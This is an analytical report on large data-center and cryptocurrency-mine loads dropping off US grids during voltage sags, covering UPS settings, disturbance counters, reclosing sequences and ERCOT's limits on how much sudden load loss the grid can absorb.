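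From November 2023, Gravois searched more systematically for moments when the combined demand of large new customers fell by more than 100 MW just as instruments recorded a fault and a jump in frequency. He found 24 events in areas with clusters of large electronic loads, and all of those loads were cryptocurrency mines. In four of the events, the fault was on the line that fed the mines, so they lost their supply and could not have ridden through it. ERCOT's later count excludes such cases.

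The combined load of the affected sites fell by between 17% and 100%, depending on the event. At individual sites, the drop was as small as about 1%. The largest event for which Gravois lists site readings, on 22 May 2024 in Central Texas, removed 432 MW, which was about two-thirds of what four mines were using and less than a third of the Virginia loss seven weeks later.

Neighboring mines can respond differently to the same fault. On 6 April 2024, a fault on one phase of a 138,000-volt line in Far West Texas cleared in three cycles. Measured across all three phases, the voltage at four nearby mines fell only to about 0.8 pu. Three of the mines dropped their entire load, while the fourth dropped less than a quarter. The same three did so repeatedly in other events, and Gravois wondered whether they had protection that trips when the phases become unbalanced. He could not check because ERCOT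 cannot see such controls and its models do not include them.

Three-phase faults caused larger load losses than single-phase faults. In Central Texas, the mines lost 17% to 40% of their load during single-phase faults, and about 66% and 67% in the two events with three-phase faults. Far West Texas had about 2,000 MW of large loads in operation when Gravois spoke in May 2025, and the faults there had mostly been single-phase. He estimated that a three-phase fault on a 345,000-volt line could remove 1,000 MW or more of load at a busy time. Another 3,500 MW or so of large loads in that area had been approved or were under study.

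Gravois updated the list at the NERC conference in February 2026. Three events since 2023 each involved a single industrial site with motor drives, and one, on 24 June 2025, involved both oil and gas sites and mines. The others involved only mines. According to Henry, NERC has issued an incident review of the Texas events in addition to its Virginia review.

Both sets of records come from American grids, so they can't show how often the same thing happens in other countries with dense clusters of data centers.

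### Whether the lost load was AI

| Date | Place | Load lost | Highest frequency | Kind of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2022 | Far West Texas | 1,560 MW | 60.235 Hz | Mostly oil, gas and other ordinary load |
| 22 May 2024 | Central Texas | 432 MW | Not given | Cryptocurrency mines |
| 10 July 2024 | Northern Virginia | 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | Data centers |
| 17 February 2025 | Northern Virginia | 1,500–1,800 MW | Not given | Data centers |
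| 22 July 2026 | Northern Virginia | 3,779–4,069 MW | 60.092 Hz | Data centers |

None of these records separates AI computing from other data center load. After the July 2024 event, NERC determined that the lost load was "exclusively data center-type load" but did not break it down further. Reuters describes the area as a hub for Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose campuses there carry web traffic, business software and storage as well as AI. The losses of 2 to 85 MW at each connection point look more like the load of ordinary cloud buildings than of the giant sites that companies now build for AI. This is weak evidence, though, because one campus can have several connection points and might drop only part of its load.

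Some of the 3,800 MW in the July 2026 event was probably AI load, since Epoch AI lists seven AI sites in Virginia and the big cloud companies also run plenty of AI on general-purpose campuses. Nobody outside the companies can say how much, because a utility's meter measures how much power a building draws, not what its servers are doing.

The Texas events provide even less evidence about how AI data centers respond to faults. The cryptocurrency mines there run a single repetitive calculation on specialized chips, which is unrelated to AI. AI sites are missing from ERCOT's list even though Texas has more of them than any other state. Their absence doesn't show that they ride through faults well, because many are new and ERCOT doesn't report how many have experienced a deep voltage sag.

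Future records may not settle the matter either, because NERC's draft rules, as Wharton reports them, put software services, AI and cryptocurrency mining in a single category called computational load. A list of events compiled under those rules will show that data centers disconnected, but not which of them were running AI.

In the recorded events, data centers of all kinds, and cryptocurrency mines, dropped off the grid during ordinary faults. The evidence is not specific to AI data centers. AI is relevant because of growth. Bauer's slides for NERC list it under the heading "Why the concern?", next to a Goldman Sachs forecast that demand for data centers will rise 160% by 2030. That forecast is a reason to expect larger events, even if none of the load lost so far was running AI.

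A rule that covered only AI sites would have missed most or all of the load that disconnected in the July 2024 event, because that event involved backup power systems and disturbance counters found in data centers generally. AI computing may bring problems of its own, particularly at training sites that run without a UPS, but none of the accounts of these events identifies such a site.

### What harm the events did

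None of these events caused a recorded blackout. In July 2024, according to NERC, neither frequency nor voltage rose far enough to threaten the grid, although operators had to act to return the voltage to its normal range. In July 2026, PJM had a high imbalance and large swings in voltage and frequency, but no significant effects on reliability. Ting concluded that there was no cascading blackout and that the grid corrected itself within minutes. At most, the public noticed flickering lights, which the faults would have caused even if every data center had stayed connected.

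The Texas event of December 2022 is the only one on the list in which power stations are known to have tripped, and it involved the least computing load. Gravois doesn't say whether low voltage, high frequency or something else tripped them.

These accounts cover only the effects on the grid. They record that data centers in Virginia switched to backup power, but not whether any servers failed in the process. ERCOT's tables for the Texas mines show only how far consumption fell, so it is unclear whether the machines kept running. No one seems to have added up the cost of the diesel that backup generators burned or of the wear on power stations that had to cut output quickly.

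Some officials find the record alarming anyway. Mark Christie, a former chairman of FERC, asked for a briefing when he learned that data centers had dropped off the PJM grid together, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the system is now at risk of being crashed from the load side". The concern is that the more demand drops at once, the harder it is for operators to take enough supply offline before the surplus damages power stations and other equipment. Ting notes that the July 2026 event was at the low end of a 3 to 5 GW scenario that had been hypothetical until then.

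The clean record is good evidence that the Eastern Interconnection can absorb a sudden loss of nearly 4,000 MW, at least on a morning like that one, when demand in the Dominion zone was at 69% of its all-time high and the rest of the grid was healthy. It is much weaker evidence about larger losses or worse conditions, partly because Dominion's protective equipment has worked properly in every Virginia event so far. In Far West Texas in 2022, a failed breaker kept the voltage low for about five times as long as the Virginia sags lasted, and hundreds of ordinary customers disconnected as a result. A stuck breaker in Loudoun County would expose data centers and ordinary customers to the same long sag, and no recorded event shows how much load would disconnect.

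## Why many data centers leave the grid at the same moment

A voltage sag reaches every data center in a region at almost the same moment. Sites that have no contact with one another leave the grid together because their equipment has similar settings and detects the same sag. The most important settings determine when a building's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches to battery and how soon it returns to grid power. At many sites, another control can prevent it from returning at all.

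### One UPS and one sag

Schneider Electric presented typical settings for its UPS units at NERC's February 2026 conference on large loads. A unit switches to battery when the voltage falls below 0.5 pu for 3 milliseconds. Once the voltage has stayed above 0.5 pu for one second, the unit starts drawing from the grid again and adds a tenth of its full load every second.

If a fault pulls the voltage down to 0.3 pu for 50 milliseconds, the UPS stops drawing power from the grid after 3 milliseconds, less than a fifth of a 60 Hz cycle. Even fast circuit breakers need about two cycles to clear a fault, so the UPS always switches off the grid first. When the voltage recovers, the UPS waits one second and then takes ten more to return fully. The 50-millisecond sag therefore keeps some or all of the load off the grid for about 11 seconds. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through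 Control of Modern Data Centers* simulates a site with the same pattern, where the UPS draws nothing from the grid during the fault, then ramps up at a set rate while the battery covers the difference.

Data centers leave the grid about 3,000 times faster than they return to it. Thousands of units can leave within a few milliseconds of each other, far too quickly for an operator to intervene.

These values are typical, but Schneider also lists a trip voltage as high as 0.85 pu, a delay before tripping as long as 200 milliseconds, and a full return that takes from one second to five minutes. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviews 160 documents on how data centers respond to grid disturbances. It gives typical settings for a standard simulation model that planners use for data centers, and these are slower than Schneider's, with a wait of 4 to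 10 seconds and a ramp of 10 to 15 seconds.

UPSs with identical settings can behave differently because a lightly loaded unit has more room before it reaches its current limit. When the voltage falls to 0.5 pu, a unit at half its rated load draws only its rated current, so it might stay on the grid through a sag that sends a fully loaded unit to battery. Behavior also varies by model: Schneider's Galaxy VX always switches to battery below 0.63 pu, while others in the family can stay on the grid down to 0.5 pu if they remain within their current limits.

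Some data centers also run their UPS in eco mode, which saves energy by feeding the servers straight from the grid. When the UPS detects a disturbance, it takes over within a few milliseconds. A site can switch between eco mode and normal operation, so its response to a sag may depend on which mode it is in at the time.

### The disturbance counter

The load lost in 2024 stayed off the grid for hours because many data centers had disturbance counters. Ordinary UPS settings alone would have returned it within seconds of each fault. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a typical counter, which moves the data center to its backup system after three voltage sags within one minute. The data center then stays on backup until staff reconnect it. Owners can use these counters with large central UPS units or small ones in the racks.

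The counter probably exists because several sags in a minute may be the start of a longer outage, and each return to the grid exposes the building to the next sag. Cooling is also a concern. According to Bauer, the Data Center Coalition told NERC that the cooling load is critical after a disturbance. Generators give a building steady power for both its servers and its cooling, but they burn some diesel.

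For one building, the rule is sensible, but it treats a utility's repeated tests of one broken line as separate disturbances.

### Sag by sag on 10 July 2024

NERC recorded the time and length of every sag that followed the failed lightning arrestor. The last column below adds the count a one-minute counter would have reached at each point.

| Sag | Seconds after the first | Length | What happened on the line | Sags in the past minute |
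|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | The arrestor failed | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | Both ends reclosed at once | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | End A reclosed for the second time | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | End B reclosed for the second time | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | End A reclosed for the third time | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | End B reclosed for the third time | 2 |

A UPS with Schneider's typical settings and no counter would have gone to battery at the first sag. The second sag came within its one-second wait and would have restarted the wait, so the unit would have been fully back on the grid 12 seconds after the first fault. The third sag would have sent it to battery again. When the fourth hit, only about 44% of its load would have been back on the grid, and that would have returned to battery. The same would have happened at the fifth and sixth sags. The unit would have been wholly or partly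 off the grid for a total of about 45 seconds, and fully back 93 seconds after the arrestor failed.

With a counter set to three sags in a minute, the site would have switched to backup power and stayed there at the third sag, 16 seconds after the first, which is exactly when the 1,260 MW left the grid. The text of NERC's review links the loss to the third reclosing attempt, but its table of times shows that the third sag came from the second attempt at one end of the line.

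The counter doesn't explain the remaining 240 MW or so. Some of it may have come from sites with rotary UPS systems. Their flywheels run down within seconds, so the diesel engine has to start before anyone can know whether a sag will last. Staff usually have to switch the load back by hand, so one sag can keep a rotary site off the grid much as three sags do at a site with a counter.

The table also shows that the later sags narrowly missed the three-in-a-minute rule. Sags 3 and 5 were 60.4 seconds apart, as were sags 4 and 6. A site that had not latched during the first four sags would not have registered three in a minute after that.

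### What other reclosing delays would have done

Dominion could have kept the typical counter from latching by making two changes to its reclosing attempts, but neither would have worked alone. If it had skipped the instantaneous reclose, the counter would still have reached three at 21.3 seconds. If it had kept the instantaneous reclose and then tested the line from only one end, the third sag would still have come at 15.9 seconds and latched the counter. Making both changes would have left sags at about 0, 16 and 76 seconds, so no minute would have contained three.

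Another option is to keep all the attempts but start the second round 46 seconds later. The sags would then have come at 0, 0.5, 62, 67, 122 and 128 seconds. No more than two would have fallen within any minute, and the sequence would have taken 128 seconds instead of 82.

A slower sequence can keep a healthy line out of service longer and leave the network weaker in the meantime. The margin would also have been only 0.4 seconds, and a site that counted sags over two minutes would still have latched. None of these sequences would have kept an ordinary UPS from switching to battery at each sag.

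Owners can solve the same problem more cheaply. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that some have set their counters to include only sags that last longer than six cycles (100 milliseconds) and fall below 0.85 pu. None of the six sags in 2024 lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, so those counters would have stayed at zero. The margin was much smaller on 17 February 2025, when a tree strike caused four sags and breakers took 5.9 cycles to clear the fault. Dominion later put the load that disconnected that day at 1,800 MW, most of which left after the third sag, as in 2024.

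An early test of the new settings came on 19 June 2025, when another fault occurred on the line that had failed in February. According to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025), about 1,300 MW of data center load at 20 Dominion facilities switched to backup power at once, and all of it returned to the grid within 20 to 90 seconds. Dominion credits the quick return to trip settings it had worked out with the data centers' owners. Part of the improvement may instead be due to the fault itself, a possibility that can't be ruled out because neither the commission nor Cheerla and Yogarathnam give the number of voltage sags. Even if the settings explain all of the improvement, they did not keep the data centers from leaving the grid at the same moment.

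### The second wave in July 2026

The 2026 fault tested the same mechanism at a larger scale. Dominion's timeline, published with Wharton's slides, shows that line 2031 opened at 7:56:09 and reclosed instantly, then reclosed at one end or the other after about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds. Those delays match the 2024 sequence to within a second, so a typical counter would again have latched at the third sag, at 7:56:25.

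The timing of the load loss fits that explanation reasonably well. PJM's exports jumped by about 3,200 MW between 7:56:15, six seconds after the first fault, and 7:56:45. Dominion logged the first loss, 2,970 MW, at 7:56:33, eight seconds after the third sag. Some load took half an hour to return, whereas an ordinary UPS would have returned to grid power within seconds of the last sag. This also suggests that counters, rotary systems or some other control kept sites on backup, but nobody has published the settings of the sites involved.

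The cause of the second wave, 1,099 MW, is harder to establish. PJM attributes it to the high voltage that followed the first disconnections. The mechanism is sound, because a UPS switches to battery when voltage is too high as well as when it is too low. With Schneider's older firmware, most models switch at 1.15 pu and the Galaxy VX at 1.25 pu. Each site that disconnects raises the voltage further for those still connected, until capacitor banks switch off or the remaining sites have wider limits.

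Dominion's timeline suggests that the last two voltage sags may instead have caused the second loss. The line reclosed for the last time at 7:57:25 at one end and 7:57:30 at the other, and Dominion logged the second loss at 7:57:40. That lag of 10 to 15 seconds is not much longer than the eight seconds between the third sag and the first logged loss. The last two sags could have switched sites to backup power if their counters allowed more than three sags or counted the first two, half a second apart, as one. High voltage fits this timeline less well, because the second loss came 67 seconds after the first and a UPS responds to voltage in a fraction of a second. A long timer on some other relay could explain the gap, however.

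In PJM's own readings, however, demand reached its lowest point at 7:56:45, 40 seconds before the final reclosing attempts began. If that time is right, nearly all the load had gone by then, and the last two sags can't have caused the second wave. Both records could be right if some UPS units from the first wave had returned to the grid before the second wave left, since total demand would then have stayed about the same.

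The voltage level doesn't establish the cause either. The scale on PJM's chart of six 230,000-volt stations ends at 244,000 volts (1.06 pu), well below the 1.15 pu at which Schneider's units trip. But voltage may have gone higher near the data centers, and other manufacturers' equipment or the sites' own relays may trip at lower voltages.

High voltage probably played some part, because operators saw it and capacitor banks tripped on it, but how much of the 1,099 MW it accounts for is unknown. Owners need wider upper voltage limits if high voltage was the cause, but if the last sags were the cause, changing the counters would remove both waves.

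### Sites that did not follow the pattern

In Virginia, some sites at every distance from the fault stayed on the grid through the voltage dip, and sites with the same owner reacted differently. A single voltage threshold for all sites can't explain this. In Texas, similar voltage dips led to very different percentages of lost load, according to a webinar by the CIGRE US National Committee (2025), an association of power engineers.

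One site in Dominion's territory dropped more load in the shallower of two voltage sags. On 3 May 2025, its voltage fell to 0.72 pu for 67 milliseconds and it dropped about 20% of its load. On 19 June, its voltage fell to 0.75 pu for 75 milliseconds and it dropped all of its load. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that the second sag lasted slightly longer, so a fixed rule combining depth and duration could explain both results. The owner may also have changed the settings between the two events. The figures give the voltage of only the worst-affected phase, so the sags may also have differed on the other two phases.

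In Ohio, one site served by the utility AEP registered four sags below 0.9 pu and dropped no load, because its control counted them differently. A 200 MW data center with an Open Compute Project design, served by PNM, a utility in New Mexico, rode through a fault that took 0.4 seconds to clear, about seven times as long as the Virginia sags of 2024. Voltage inside the building fell to 0.50 pu, current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes, and the servers kept drawing full power from the grid. The case shows that at least one large data center of an existing design can ride through a long sag to half voltage. It doesn't show what the same site would do at the 0.25 to 0.40 pu of the 2024 event, where drawing full power would take two and a half to four times the normal current.

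Engineers often can't explain such differences, because a meter at the point where a site connects to the grid records only the power the site draws. A drop in server activity can look exactly like a transfer to batteries. The Energy Systems Integration Group's *Large Load Disturbance Events* calls for high-resolution meters at each facility. Even a good meter doesn't record the site's settings, so engineers usually end up asking the owner.

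Some faults disconnect only part of the data center load. One fault in Ohio removed 428 MW of 814 MW, or 53%, and single faults in Ireland from 2022 to 2025 removed between 16% and 52%. These partial losses are still consistent with correlated failure. As the beta-factor example showed, a shared cause that disconnects each site with a probability of one half makes very large losses far more likely than independent failures would. Planners who assume that every site will leave overestimate the loss, but those who rely on the average response may badly underestimate it.

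### What the sites share

Data centers near each other experience the same voltage dip at the same time, and on a small grid a single fault can cause a dip everywhere. EirGrid and SONI's *Large Demand Facility Fault Ride-Through Issue and Proposed Solutions* (2025), from the grid operators of Ireland and Northern Ireland, reports that a fault on the island's main high-voltage lines usually causes a dip across the entire island. On 8 May 2025, a short fault far from the affected data centers led them to drop 387 MW, 52% of all data center demand at that moment. The other 48% stayed connected, so location explains why sites experience the same dip but not why so many respond to it the same way.

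Data centers respond similarly partly because their equipment comes with the same factory settings. Schneider's Galaxy range covers units from 20 kilovolt-amperes to 1.5 megavolt-amperes, and the older firmware gives all of them the same one-second wait and, by default, the same ten-second ramp. Two unrelated owners can end up with matching behavior if neither changes the settings. Owners can also reuse their own reference designs, a practice Savalia blamed in Power Magazine.

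Data centers with equipment from different makers still share an industry standard, the ITIC curve. The curve, from the Information Technology Industry Council, specifies which voltages computer equipment should tolerate and for how long. *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control* (2026) groups it with SEMI F47, a similar guideline for chipmaking equipment. Under the ITIC curve, equipment should survive a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds and a sag to 70% of nominal voltage for half a second.

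The 2024 sags, at 0.25 to 0.40 pu for 42 to 66 milliseconds, were outside the computer industry's curve. A designer who followed the curve would expect the servers to be at risk and would have the UPS take over, whichever company made it. Dominion's breakers cleared the faults about as fast as breakers on a 230,000-volt line can, since even two cycles take 33 milliseconds. A utility that follows good practice therefore can't clear a severe nearby fault fast enough to keep the sag within the curve, and the servers need help from the UPS. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) found that grid operators in Texas and the central United States had also drawn on the curve for their own requirements or proposals.

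The utility's reclosing sequence is also common to every site, and nobody had coordinated it with the counters. Savalia calls this the oldest failure mode in protection engineering. Engineers who protect a power network stagger their devices so that the one closest to a fault operates first and the others wait a few cycles. Data centers have thousands of nearly identical devices with no such order. Savalia argues that the industry should write its own ride-through settings before regulators do, so he has an interest in this explanation, but the 2024 times support it. The line could produce three sags in 16 seconds, so three in a minute was a bad threshold for the counters.

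ESIG compares the situation to the 2003 North American blackout, when many generators disconnected at once because of protection settings that each made sense in isolation. The design error is similar, but losing generators left the grid short of power, while losing data centers leaves it with a surplus.

### A firmware change

Schneider's newer firmware changes what the UPS does during a voltage sag. The company listed protecting the critical load as the older version's only mission. For the newer version, it also lists protecting the grid.

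Between 0.5 and 0.85 pu, an updated unit draws power from both the grid and the battery for at least five seconds. The battery covers the shortfall, so the unit doesn't hit its current limit and part of the load stays on the grid. Between 0.15 and 0.5 pu, the battery carries the whole load, but the unit stays in its normal operating mode so that it can return quickly if the voltage recovers within 1.5 seconds. Below 0.15 pu, the voltage must recover within 0.25 seconds for a quick return. Once the voltage rises above 0.9 pu, the unit returns to 90% of its power within 0.3 seconds. After a longer interruption, it waits one second and ramps up slowly, as it did before the update.

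At the voltages of 10 July 2024, the battery would have carried the whole load through each sag. The unit would have been back to 90% within 0.3 seconds every time, even before the second sag, which came half a second after the first. Over the six sags, it would have been off the grid for a total of about 2 seconds, compared with 45 seconds under the old settings. The grid would still have lost the demand during each sag, but generators can speed up only a little in a third of a second.

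The update also raises the upper voltage limit. Units that used to leave the grid at 1.15 pu now run normally for at least five seconds at up to 1.20 pu, which would help prevent a second wave of disconnections if high voltage causes it.

The firmware can't fix everything that kept load off the grid in Virginia. A disturbance counter may sit in the owner's separate controls, which a UPS update doesn't change, and a site with an old counter would still latch at the third sag. Rotary systems would still start their engines, and cooling motors have their own controls. Schneider's slides also don't give the number of units running the new version, and Savalia concedes that some equipment already in service can't ride through at all. Some of that equipment needs a redesign that takes years.

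## How large a sudden loss of demand a grid can absorb

The Eastern Interconnection absorbed a sudden loss of about 3,800 MW of demand in July 2026 without a blackout. Whether a smaller grid could do the same depends on its load-loss limit, the largest sudden loss of demand it can take without risking further disconnections. Beyond that limit, frequency or voltage rises so far that generators and other equipment may disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection disturbs the grid again. ERCOT first put the limit for Texas at 2,600 MW and later at 3,200 MW.

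### What sets the limit

The spinning generators and motors on a grid store kinetic energy (ERCOT, *Inertia*, 2018). This inertia determines how fast frequency rises in the first moments after a loss of demand. Engineers measure the stored energy in gigawatt-seconds (GW-s), and 1 GW-s could supply 1 GW for one second. ERCOT (2023) found that the lowest level in Texas during periods of scarce reserves between January 2019 and June 2022 was 200 GW-s. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through electronics and add no rotating inertia.

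The initial speed of the rise follows from the stored energy:

rate of rise = lost load × 60 Hz / (2 × stored energy)

On a grid with 200 GW-s of inertia, a sudden loss of 2,600 MW of demand initially raises frequency by 0.39 Hz per second, and a loss of 3,800 MW raises it by 0.57 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, frequency would rise from 60 to 60.4 Hz in about one second after the smaller loss and in 0.7 seconds after the larger.

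Governors and batteries have to stop the rise in frequency. A governor cuts its generator's output in proportion to the rise. On a common setting, a 5% rise (3 Hz) would take a generator from full output to zero, so a 0.4 Hz rise cuts output by about 13% of capacity. To offset a 2,600 MW loss of demand this way, a grid needs about 19,500 MW of responsive generators, each running far enough above its minimum output to make the cut. Late at night, many power stations are already near their minimum and can cut little more.

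The last part of the limit is the frequency ceiling that operators don't want the grid to exceed. It has to be some margin below the frequency at which generators start to disconnect, because operators can't be sure how every plant will behave.

### Megawatts per hertz

Dividing the load lost in past events by the rise in frequency gives a rough measure of how stiff each grid is.

| Event | Load lost | Rise in frequency | Ratio |
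|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern grid, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 0.047 Hz | 32,000 MW per Hz |
| Eastern grid, July 2026 | 3,800 MW | 0.092 Hz | 41,000 MW per Hz |
| Texas, December 2022 | 1,560 MW | 0.235 Hz | 6,600 MW per Hz |

The eastern grid may not have become stiffer between 2024 and 2026. The calculation assumes that frequency was exactly 60 Hz before each event, but it normally varies by a few hundredths of a hertz. If it had been 60.01 Hz just before the 2024 event, the rise would have been 0.037 Hz and the ratio about 40,500, which would account for nearly all of the difference. The load figures are also uncertain, and the published totals for July 2026 give ratios between 41,000 and 44,000.

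The ratio also varies with the hour, because different power stations are running, and with the size of the event, because governors ignore very small frequency deviations. In the Texas event, 112 MW of generation also tripped, offsetting some of the surplus. Subtracting those 112 MW lowers the Texas ratio to about 6,200.

Smaller events suggest the Texas figure is about right. According to ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads*, frequency typically rose to between 60.02 and 60.04 Hz when large loads in Texas cut their consumption during faults. At 6,600 MW per Hz, that implies losses of about 130 to 260 MW. Most of the losses at cryptocurrency mines that Gravois lists were in or near that range.

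At the same ratio, losing the 3,800 MW of demand that left the eastern grid in July 2026 would have pushed the frequency in Texas to about 60.57 Hz. The rise would have been more than six times the one in the east, and the frequency would have been well above the 60.4 Hz ceiling that ERCOT reportedly uses. The estimate is uncertain because it applies the ratio to a loss more than twice as large as the one it came from, and because Texas has added many batteries since 2022. Even if those batteries let the grid absorb a fifth more lost demand for the same rise in frequency, it would still have reached about 60.48 Hz.

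### How ERCOT reached 2,600 MW, then 3,200 MW

ERCOT based its first limit on grid conditions at 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024. According to ERCOT's *FAQ*, which answers questions from the industry, this was the moment in its records when running plants had the least room to cut output at a moderate level of inertia. The hours with the lowest inertia were not the most dangerous, because wind and solar farms tend to be producing a lot then and can cut their output. ERCOT made no adjustment for power stations or batteries added later, and it assumed that the lost load never came back.

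ERCOT's *Large Load Survey and Request for Information of Voltage Ride-Through Capabilities* (2025), a notice to the industry, concluded that under certain operating conditions the grid could lose about 2,600 MW of demand without exceeding its frequency limit. The notice doesn't give that limit in hertz. Grid Monitor, a company that sells summaries of ERCOT's meetings, gives it as 60.4 Hz in its *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025). That is 0.4 Hz above the normal 60 Hz, so the ratio is 6,500 MW per Hz, almost the same as in December 2022, which supports the 60.4 Hz figure. The *FAQ* calls the inertia "moderate" and gives no value.

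Texas plans for the sudden loss of a power station in a similar way. Du and Rao report in *Stability impacts of providing frequency response from IBRs in lower inertia regions* that ERCOT keeps enough reserves to lose 2,805 MW of generation without frequency falling below 59.4 Hz. Customers are disconnected automatically starting at 59.3 Hz. ERCOT therefore allows frequency to fall by 0.6 Hz after a loss of generation, but to rise by only 0.4 Hz after a loss of load.

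Texas's required minimum frequency response is weaker than ERCOT's limit implies. Texas RE lists the minimum as 412 MW per 0.1 Hz, or 4,120 MW per Hz. At that rate, a 2,600 MW loss of demand would raise frequency by 0.63 Hz. The minimum covers the period from 6 to 60 seconds after a disturbance, so it isn't directly comparable with a ratio based on peak frequency. Still, the 2,600 MW limit relies on Texas performing better than its minimum.

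ERCOT based its first limit on the worst case it had found, so the grid could absorb a larger loss at most other times. Industry representatives asked how often conditions are that bad, and ERCOT promised more data. The answer affects cost, because a fixed limit restricts customers all year to protect the grid during a few hours.

ERCOT was still using the 2,600 MW figure in September 2025, when its *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025) credited the number to the operations staff. By spring 2026 the limit was 3,200 MW. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), a legal filing supporting its proposed ride-through rule, cites a "Load Loss Threshold Analysis" of 11 December 2025 for the new figure. The link leads to different slides from that day, *Status Update* (Kang, 2025), which test voltage settings for large loads and don't derive a limit. The filing doesn't explain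 the increase either.

Batteries are a plausible reason. They can cut their output or start charging in a fraction of a second, and in the March 2024 snapshot they provided only 582 MW of the grid's ability to reduce power. Madam's *Online stability assessment at ERCOT* reports that Texas had 10,193 MW of batteries by May 2025. ERCOT had announced in the *FAQ* that it was extending its analysis to more recent cases with newer resources. A larger battery fleet could easily supply another 600 MW, but ERCOT may instead have changed the ceiling, the inertia or the snapshot.

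Both limits apply to load that stays off the grid. Later simulations in *Status Update* (Kang, 2026) compared sites that returned within one second of the voltage recovering with sites that took two. The grid performed well in both cases, even with inertia reduced from about 201 to 174 GW-s or with another 4 GW of large loads. A data center that drops out for a second therefore counts much less toward the limits than one whose disturbance counter keeps it on generators for an hour.

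### Four groups of large loads

In May 2026, ERCOT compared the limit with the load that a single fault could remove (Cheng 2026, *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*). The study used a model of the 2028 grid with about 20 GW of large loads, including eight new sites totaling 3.9 GW that planned to connect before July. Engineers simulated a three-phase fault at 147 buses (the junctions where lines meet inside substations), 137 on the 345,000-volt network and 10 on the 138,000-volt network. In every simulation, the breakers cleared the fault normally. Four groups of sites could lose more than 3,200 MW at once.

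| Group | Region | Approved capacity | Load that could disconnect | Level of use at which the loss reaches 3,200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North and North Central | 6,684 MW | 5,957 MW | 54% |
| 2 | North and North Central | 6,510 MW | 5,791 MW | 55% |
| 3 | West | 5,760 MW | 5,438 MW | 59% |
| 4 | West | 6,141 MW | 5,914 MW | 54% |

The last column is calculated from Cheng's figures and assumes that the same share of each group disconnects regardless of how heavily the sites are loaded. The approved capacities add up to about 25 GW, more than the total in the study, so some sites must belong to more than one group and the four losses can't be added together.

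ERCOT modeled every site at its full approved capacity, which large loads rarely reach. None of the four groups currently draws 3,200 MW, so none can lose that much. An earlier study had the same weakness. It modeled 3,055 MW of large electronic loads in West Texas, although the highest consumption ERCOT had observed was 2,026 MW, and found that one fault could remove 1,500 to 2,500 MW. The largest loss at a cluster of mines up to then was 432 MW. ERCOT said this was because no three-phase fault had recently hit the 345,000-volt network close to enough of these sites.

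The faults in the 2026 study were also more severe than most real ones, since most faults on the Texas lines that Gravois examined involved a single phase. But ERCOT assumed that the breakers always worked, although one failed in Far West Texas in 2022.

ERCOT answers the objection about size by arguing that demand will grow. Developers have asked it to study more than 410,000 MW of large loads for connection by 2030, more than four times the highest demand Texas has ever had. About 92% of these loads are computational. ERCOT concedes that nobody knows how much will be built, and a list of requests is poor evidence of future demand.

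The approved capacity is better evidence. The groups would reach the limit at 54 to 59% of the power ERCOT has already approved. In May 2025, Gravois put the highest simultaneous consumption of all approved large loads in Texas at 3,352 MW out of 6,779 MW, or 49%, and some of those sites were probably still being built. This is fairly strong support for premise 2, that the sites' combined reaction can exceed what a grid can absorb. The support is for the Texas grid in the next few years, since the premise isn't true of Texas yet.

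As a fallback, ERCOT may impose operating limits to cap demand if a group's consumption exceeds 3,200 MW or looks likely to, according to its June notice, *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026). In *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update*, from the same month, Cheng and Huang (2026) reported that ERCOT was tracking the consumption of all four groups and preparing plans with the companies that own the lines. If ERCOT imposes limits, sites that can't ride through a fault could have to reduce their consumption while the grid is otherwise healthy. An owner can avoid this by changing the site's settings or equipment, according to the flowchart in ERCOT's *Large Electronic Load (LEL) Interim Voltage Ride Through Assessment* (2025).

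The cap can be lower than 3,200 MW. A site that can ride through a voltage sag still loses power if breakers disconnect its line to clear the fault. Under a preliminary method that Cheng described, ERCOT would subtract that site's load from the cap. If an 800 MW site lost its line, the vulnerable sites around it could lose no more than 2,400 MW in total. A 2025 planning rule helps limit this reduction by preventing new projects from connecting in a way that lets one ordinary fault cut off more than 1,000 MW.

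Huang (2026), in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, proposed writing the 3,200 MW limit into ERCOT's planning rules. If the loss in a study exceeded the limit, planners would first look for a transmission project costing less than $200 million. If there was none, ERCOT could reduce the amount of load it allowed to connect, with real-time cuts as the last resort. Huang also rejected paying generators and batteries to cut power quickly when frequency rises, because this new service "would not be effective". Huang doesn't explain why in the slides, but the four groups exceed the limit by 2,200 to 2,800 MW, and a service on that scale would be very large for Texas.

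### When voltage is the tighter limit

Judged by frequency alone, the eastern grid seems to have a wide margin for absorbing a sudden loss of demand. If the ratios from 2024 and 2026 held for much larger losses, losing about 13,000 to 16,500 MW would push that grid to 60.4 Hz. The two data center pockets in northern Virginia have a combined peak of at most 6,434 MW, so losing all of it would raise frequency no more than about halfway to that level. This extrapolation is crude, and the 60.4 Hz ceiling comes from Texas and may not suit the eastern grid.

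A large grid helps less with voltage than with frequency. After a sudden loss of demand in Virginia, every generator from Florida to Canada slows the rise in frequency. Voltage depends on reactive power, which doesn't travel well over long distances, so only equipment near the lost load can do much to lower the voltage. A dense cluster of data centers can therefore have a voltage problem after a loss that hardly changes the frequency.

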